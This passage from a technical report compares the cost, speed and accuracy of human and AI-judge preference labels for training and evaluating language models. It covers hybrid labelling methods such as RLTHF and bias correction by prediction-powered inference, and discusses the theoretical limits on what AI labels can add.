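| 3,500 human labels | $2,350 | $2,350 | $2,350 |
| Total | $9,780 | $4,720 | $2,380 |
| Ratio without testing and human labels | 12 | 37 | about 3,000 |
| Ratio with them | 6 | 13 | 26 |

With GPT-6 Luna, human labels account for almost 99% of the total. Even a free judge could not raise the ratio above 92,000 / 3,500, or about 26. In general,

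highest possible ratio = pairs to label / human labels needed to check the judge

The limit may be lower for a developer who follows the study exactly. For summaries, Lee and colleagues sampled 15% of the training pairs, about 14,000, before applying their confidence filter. Buying 14,000 labels to keep 3,500 would limit the ratio to about 7.

A developer who has already settled on a prompt needs far fewer human labels. For about $200, three people could label 100 pairs, which would usually be enough for Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test. But 100 pairs are too few for choosing between prompts whose agreement rates differ by one or two percentage points.

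Staff time is harder to price. Dubois and colleagues had difficulty using ChatGPT as a judge because it often declined to choose, saying the choice depended on personal preference. They made it more likely to produce the words they wanted, and had it return a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict in a fixed format. If such work took an engineer a week, the salary could exceed the $3,000 that the AlpacaFarm project spent on human labels for training. For a company that labels millions of pairs with the same prompt, that salary would add little to the cost of each label.

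Human labelling has setup costs too. AlpacaFarm paid candidates $6.50 each for a qualification round, or about $220 if all 34 finished it. Five of the researchers had already labelled a shared set of pairs to supply the answers for this round. The researchers later dropped an annotator who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time and discarded that person's labels. This check cost little, but it removed some disagreement between GPT-4 and the human panel before the researchers measured agreement between the two.

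### The price of a correct label

The ratios treat one human label and one AI label as equally valuable. In the earlier example, a person and an AI judge were each right on 80% of pairs, but only the judge repeated its mistakes. The next table adds prices to that example, using AlpacaFarm's $0.30 for a person and Fable 5.2's $0.018 for the judge.

| Labels for each pair | Price per pair | Pairs labelled correctly | Price per correct label |
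|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $0.30 | 80% | $0.38 |
| Majority of three people | $0.90 | 90% | $1.00 |
| Majority of nine people | $2.70 | 98% | $2.75 |
| One AI label | $0.018 | 80% | $0.023 |
| Majority of three AI labels | $0.054 | 80% | $0.068 |

The single AI label is by far the cheapest per correct label, but this measure does not count the harm that wrong labels do. Using three people instead of one costs another $0.60 per pair and corrects about 10 pairs in 100, so each extra correct label costs about $6. That may be worth paying for a test set, where every wrong label distorts the results.

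Unlike the judge in the example, real AI judges vary a little when a developer adds randomness, but querying them repeatedly can make the labels worse. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 write 16 explanations per pair with the two responses in each order, then averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 76.2% with a little randomness and to 72.8% with the most. At the GPT-4 prices used in the study, each of these labels would have cost $0.91, more than the study's estimate for a label from a person.

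For training data, a developer may do better by labeling more pairs than by relabeling the same ones. $900 would buy three human labels for each of 1,000 pairs, one human label for each of 3,000 pairs, or one label from Fable 5.2 for each of about 50,000 pairs. Labeling more pairs would not remove errors that the AI judge makes consistently.

### When comparing costs more than writing

People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but Sharma and colleagues point out that comparing may cost more than writing when a language model does it, because the model has to read both answers.

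The relative prices of input and output tokens determine whether comparing two answers costs more than writing one. A judge that sees two answers in both orders reads four answers' worth of text. In 2023, GPT-4's output cost twice as much per token as its input, so writing one answer cost the same as reading two of that length, and comparing two answers always cost more than writing one. Output from Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Luna costs five times as much as input, so writing a long answer can now cost more than comparing two.

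Instructions and explanations add to the cost of comparing answers. With a 100-token question, 400 tokens of instructions, a 61-token explanation and answers of 300 tokens each, comparing two answers with Fable 5.2 costs about $0.022 and writing one costs about $0.013. Writing costs more than comparing only when answers are longer than about 1,500 tokens, assuming the model writes without reasoning first.

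Sharma and colleagues found that training on GPT-4's answers worked at least as well as training on its preference labels. Short answers cost less than labels, so a developer with access to a stronger model could save money by training on its short answers instead and get an equally good policy. A developer training the strongest model available has no better model to copy, so preference labels may still be worth their higher price.

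### Hours instead of days

AI labels also save time, which can matter even when they save little money. Dubois and colleagues estimate that one round of an experiment takes hours with AI judges and days with people. They planned to spread about 20,000 human comparisons over two weeks. At 43 seconds each, that is about 240 hours of work, or 15 hours for each of 16 annotators. Most of the two weeks would therefore be spent waiting for people to do the work, while an AI judge can process many pairs at once.

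Human labelling was the slowest part of each experiment. When the policy was trained with PPO, performance peaked in less than two hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Replacing human labelling let researchers try several methods in the time one had taken before.

Faster labelling also makes it practical to update the labels as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues warn that the reward model can otherwise become "stale". Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model would help, but takes time even with an AI judge. They avoided both steps by having the judge score responses directly during training.

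That shortcut can cost more than ordinary AI labels because the judge has to score every response the policy writes. The study's main training runs went through their prompts eight times, so 100,000 prompts would require 800,000 scores. At 830 tokens per query, the input alone would cost about $66 with GPT-6 Luna and $5,300 with Fable 5.2. Each figure is roughly three times the price of labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries with the same model. Lee and colleagues used the smallest version of PaLM 2 as the judge in these experiments to save computing power.

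## Did combining human and AI labels work better than either alone?

Pooling human and AI labels in one training set has not worked better than human labels alone. Mixtures have done better when researchers chose which pairs people labeled or how much each label counted. However, the largest reported gains come from experiments where a reward model or simulated people supplied some or all of the "human" labels.

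### Pooling the labels

Lee and colleagues found no improvement from adding AI labels to human labels when training models to summarize. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on both human and PaLM 2 labels, then used each to train a policy. Evaluators preferred the mixed-label policy to the SFT baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the human-label policy. The difference was not statistically significant. After correction for length, the win rates were 61% and 67%. In a direct comparison, the mixed-label policy beat the human-label policy 48% of the time.

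This experiment tested whether AI labels add anything to human labels, rather than the reverse. The mixed policy's 71% win rate matches that of the policy trained on AI labels alone in the main experiment, so there is no sign of a gain from adding human labels either. But the researchers held several evaluation sessions, and the two figures may come from different ones.

The AI labels seem to have covered the same pairs as the human labels, which would have limited what they could add. If the two labels for a pair disagree, their effects on the reward model largely cancel out, and if they agree, the second label adds some confidence but no new example. Lee and colleagues suggested two alternatives they had not tried: training on AI labels first and then having people compare the improved policy's responses, or collecting far more AI labels than human ones.

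The second suggestion resembles an experiment by Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They trained reward models on 45,000 human votes from Arena, on 110,000 Gemini 3 Flash labels for different Arena pairs, and on both sets together. The model trained on human votes alone had the lowest loss on new pairs. The model trained on both sets had the next lowest, even though it had more than three times as many training pairs as the human-only model.

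Driss and colleagues then let each pair count by a different amount:

loss = w₁ × (loss on pair 1) + w₂ × (loss on pair 2) + …

Every training pair starts with a weight of 1. The researchers train the reward model and measure its loss on a small, high-quality target set. They then calculate how that loss would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more. They raise the weights of pairs that would have reduced the loss, lower the others and repeat. With these weights, the AI labels alone came much closer to the human votes, and the mixture of the two did better than either alone.

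The human votes in that comparison also had learned weights, so the gain seems to come from the AI labels. But the method needs a target set with good labels, and the study's two target sets contain 3,000 and 6,796 pairs. Even the reward model trained "only" on AI labels therefore depended on other labels to choose its weights. Driss and colleagues also didn't train any policies, and a better reward model doesn't always produce a better policy.

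### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This understates human bias a little, since people share biases too, but it explains why a mixture might help. According to Lambert, later work found the best balance on broader tests by sending a set of challenging pairs to people and most of the rest to an AI judge.

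In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues had people label selected pairs and an AI judge label the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) adopted the same division for their own training data in *Who Should We Listen to More?* MultiPref, the chat dataset with four human labels per pair, suits research on which pairs need a person and which need a specialist. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four labels come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from crowdworkers. Each label also records how long the annotator took and whether the preference was clear or slight.

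Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find the AI labels most likely to be wrong:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels.
3. They score the same pairs with the reward model and sort them by how strongly it supports the AI's choice. Strong support suggests that the label fits the general pattern. Weak or negative support suggests a mistake or a hard pair.
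4. They reverse the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label the next group.
5. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the best-supported AI labels. They leave out the doubtful ones in between, and then return to step 3.

To save effort, the researchers ran this procedure on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset. People labelled 6% of Anthropic's pairs and 7% of OpenAI's summary pairs, or about a quarter of the pairs in the random samples. The researchers then trained policies on each set of labels with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the policies' responses with those of the SFT baseline.

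| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, adjusted | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted mixture beat every other set, including the one labelled entirely by humans. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the mixture's 2-point lead over the adjusted human labels is only modest evidence that it is better. Its 9-point lead over the AI labels on Anthropic's data is far too large to be chance.

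The "human" labels in the mixture were existing labels that Xu and colleagues had adjusted. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, which changed 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the summary labels. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, especially among the hard pairs that their method selects. But the adjustment also makes the labels much easier for another reward model to learn. Their final reward models matched the adjusted labels about 90% of the time, whereas people in the original projects agreed with each other or with researchers only 63 to 77% of the time.

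The study therefore shows that a few well-chosen labels can reproduce the judgments of a reward model whose training required all the human labels. Ordinary annotators would probably help less, because they disagree most on the pairs the method would send them. The original human labels, the closest in the table to what a developer could buy, did slightly better than GPT-4o's on Anthropic's data and about as well on summaries.

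How the researchers used the human labels mattered as much as having them. In a test on Anthropic's data that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds without repeating the human labels or dropping doubtful AI labels raised the reward model's accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both steps, it reached 87.7%. Five rounds with both steps but no human labels left it at 75.7%. Like the experiments on pooling, this suggests that a small number of human labels has little effect when they are mixed with many more AI labels and every label counts equally.

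The method can also miss consistent bias in the AI labels. If GPT-4o occasionally chose a wrong explanation of why bread goes stale, the reward model might detect the error because it broke the pattern of the other labels. If GPT-4o favoured long answers throughout, that preference would become the pattern, so the reward model would strongly support those labels and they would end up in the group treated as reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from that group, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and can reveal only a major mismatch.

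### Deciding whose preferences need a human label

Ding and colleagues study AI judges that predict a particular person's preferences from a written profile. They look for doubtful labels by comparing different models. Because a judge may predict some people's preferences well and others' badly, they want to use human labels for the people whose preferences it predicts worst.

For each pair, let p be the judge's probability that the person prefers the first response, and let μ be the average probability from three larger models. The expected error of the judge's label is

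μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

The expected error is 0.57 when the judge's estimate is 90% and the larger models' estimate is 30%, but only 0.25 when the estimates are 55% and 50%. The method therefore prioritises confident labels that the larger models contradict over labels that are merely uncertain. It then adjusts the priorities to favour people whose preferences the labels represent poorly and any group the developer has marked as important.

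Policies were scored on how well they predicted each person's preferences. With human labels on 20% of pairs, they recovered 75 to 86% of the gap between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on correct ones. The people were synthetic, with generated profiles and preferences, so the result supports the selection method but doesn't show how it would work with real, inconsistent annotators. The method would also miss any bias that the judge shares with the three larger models.

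### Correcting a win rate with a few human labels

A developer who only wants to know a win rate can correct for an AI judge's bias without finding the individual mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that an uncorrected win rate from an AI judge measures the judge's preferences instead of people's:

AI win rate = π × a + (1 − π) × (1 − b)

An AI judge gives a model a win rate of πa + (1 − π)(1 − b), where π is the win rate that people would give the model, a is the share of its wins that the judge recognises, and b is the share of its losses that the judge recognises. Suppose people like two models equally, and the judge recognises 90% of the new model's wins but only 70% of its losses. The judge agrees with people 80% of the time but gives the new model a win rate of 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%, when the true figure is 50%. More AI labels would make the estimate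 more precise but would not remove this bias.

The correction requires people to label a random sample of the same pairs. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the estimate is

AI average over all pairs + average of (human label − AI label) over the pairs people labelled

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels on a sample to correct an AI judge's win rate on the full set. Suppose people give the new model a 51% win rate on a sample of 500 pairs, and the judge gives it 61% on the same sample. Adding the difference of −10 points to the judge's 60% on the full set gives a corrected win rate of 50%. The method works even for biases that nobody has thought to look for, because it measures their total effect on the win rate. The sample has to be random, because the judge would look worse than it is if people labelled only the doubtful pairs.

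The correction is itself uncertain because it comes from only 500 pairs. A weight, λ, makes better use of the data:

human average + λ × (AI average over all pairs − AI average over the pairs people labelled)

Setting λ to 1 gives roughly the previous estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI labels. At values in between, the AI labels mainly show whether the human sample happened to contain unusually many wins and how much to adjust for that.

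If an AI judge agrees with people 80% of the time and errs equally often in each direction, and people like the two models equally, the correlation between human and AI labels, ρ, is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. With unlimited AI labels, the best λ is also 0.6, and the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² = 0.64 of what human labels alone would give. The 500 human labels combined with the AI labels then give the same precision as 500 / 0.64 ≈ 780 human labels alone. With λ set to 1, the equivalent would be 625. With 5,000 AI labels and the best λ for that number, it would be about 740.

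| Agreement rate, evenly matched models | Correlation | What 500 human labels are worth with unlimited AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 560 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 600 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 780 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 980 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,390 |

The agreement rate in the first row is close to what recent AI judges reached with users in *DSArena*. At that rate, the AI labels add only about 11% to the value of the human labels. The gain is small partly because people disagree with each other, which limits how often any judge can agree with them.

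Sometimes a developer needs a pass or fail instead of a win rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to estimate the AI judge's error rates, then adjusts the pass mark for them. Suppose a model may fail on at most 10% of prompts, and the judge flags 80% of real failures and 5% of good responses. The judge should then flag at most 0.05 + (0.80 − 0.05) × 0.10 = 12.5% of responses. A real test would also need to allow for error in the estimated rates.

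### Can AI labels do more than double the data?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate when labels are binary, people label a random sample, and the method uses only the labels, not the items' content. Under these conditions, AI labels can multiply the value of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human labels. Unless that correlation is perfect, buying more AI labels cannot get a developer past this limit.

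The paper's subtitle, *LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data*, refers to a narrower theorem, which applies when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model under evaluation. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so AI labels can at most double the value of the human ones. For example, a new model might answer 90% of questions correctly while the judge grades 85% of its answers accurately. This is common when a company tests a model that is better than any available judge.

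The theorem doesn't apply to the evenly matched models in the example above, because the judge's 80% agreement is well above their 50% win rate. The increase from 500 to 780 follows from the more general limit, which would allow more than doubling if agreement exceeded about 85%. Dorner and colleagues found that the gain from GPT-4's labels on MT-Bench stayed below a factor of two for all six models, though it came close for some. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain from binary AI labels exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

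A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving. If a model succeeds on 90% of prompts and a judge approves 90% of its responses at random, the judge's labels will match the true outcomes 82% of the time. The judge's average is correct, but its labels have zero correlation with the outcomes and so produce no saving.

Dorner and colleagues describe ways around the limit of two. Judging may be much easier than doing the task, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could raise the limit to four. People could also label a planned sample instead of a random one, although in the paper's experiments this rarely gained more than a factor of two on the strongest models. The limit applies to any cheap and biased source of labels, including poorly instructed crowdworkers used in place of experts.

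### From evaluation to training

These limits apply to estimating an average score, not to how many human labels a developer needs for training. Xu and colleagues used about one-fifteenth of the human labels, which doesn't contradict the twofold limit. They chose the pairs deliberately, and a reward model can apply what it learns from one pair to others. A reward model can also be useful even if it is biased.

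The same kind of correction can still help in training, because the training loss is also an average. In principle, a developer could calculate the loss with AI labels on every pair, then add the average difference between the losses with human and AI labels on the pairs that people labelled. Ding and colleagues tested a correction based on this idea. It made little difference to how well policies predicted preferences on average, but it improved predictions for the people the policies had served worst. A correction for bias would be expected to matter for these people, because a consistent error that affects only some users can be hidden in an average.

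Theory from 2026 also addresses how to spend a fixed budget. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats human comparisons as a middle option, cheaper than exact correct answers but more informative than AI labels alone, and analyses how best to learn from human comparisons and AI labels together. For a simplified linear model, Driss and colleagues prove that if AI labels contain even small consistent errors, training on all of them and then fine-tuning on a few correct labels can leave some of the error. They also prove that using the correct labels to select which AI labels to train on removes the error as the pool grows, provided enough of the AI labels are right.

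Their experiments suggest a practical version of this for developers with a few thousand good labels. Starting from 33,000 Arena votes, Driss and colleagues added varying numbers of science, maths and coding pairs with more reliable labels. At every budget, the reward model did best when they set aside 250 of these pairs to learn the weights and trained on the rest. The experiment didn't include AI labels, so this split is still untested on a mixture of human and AI labels.
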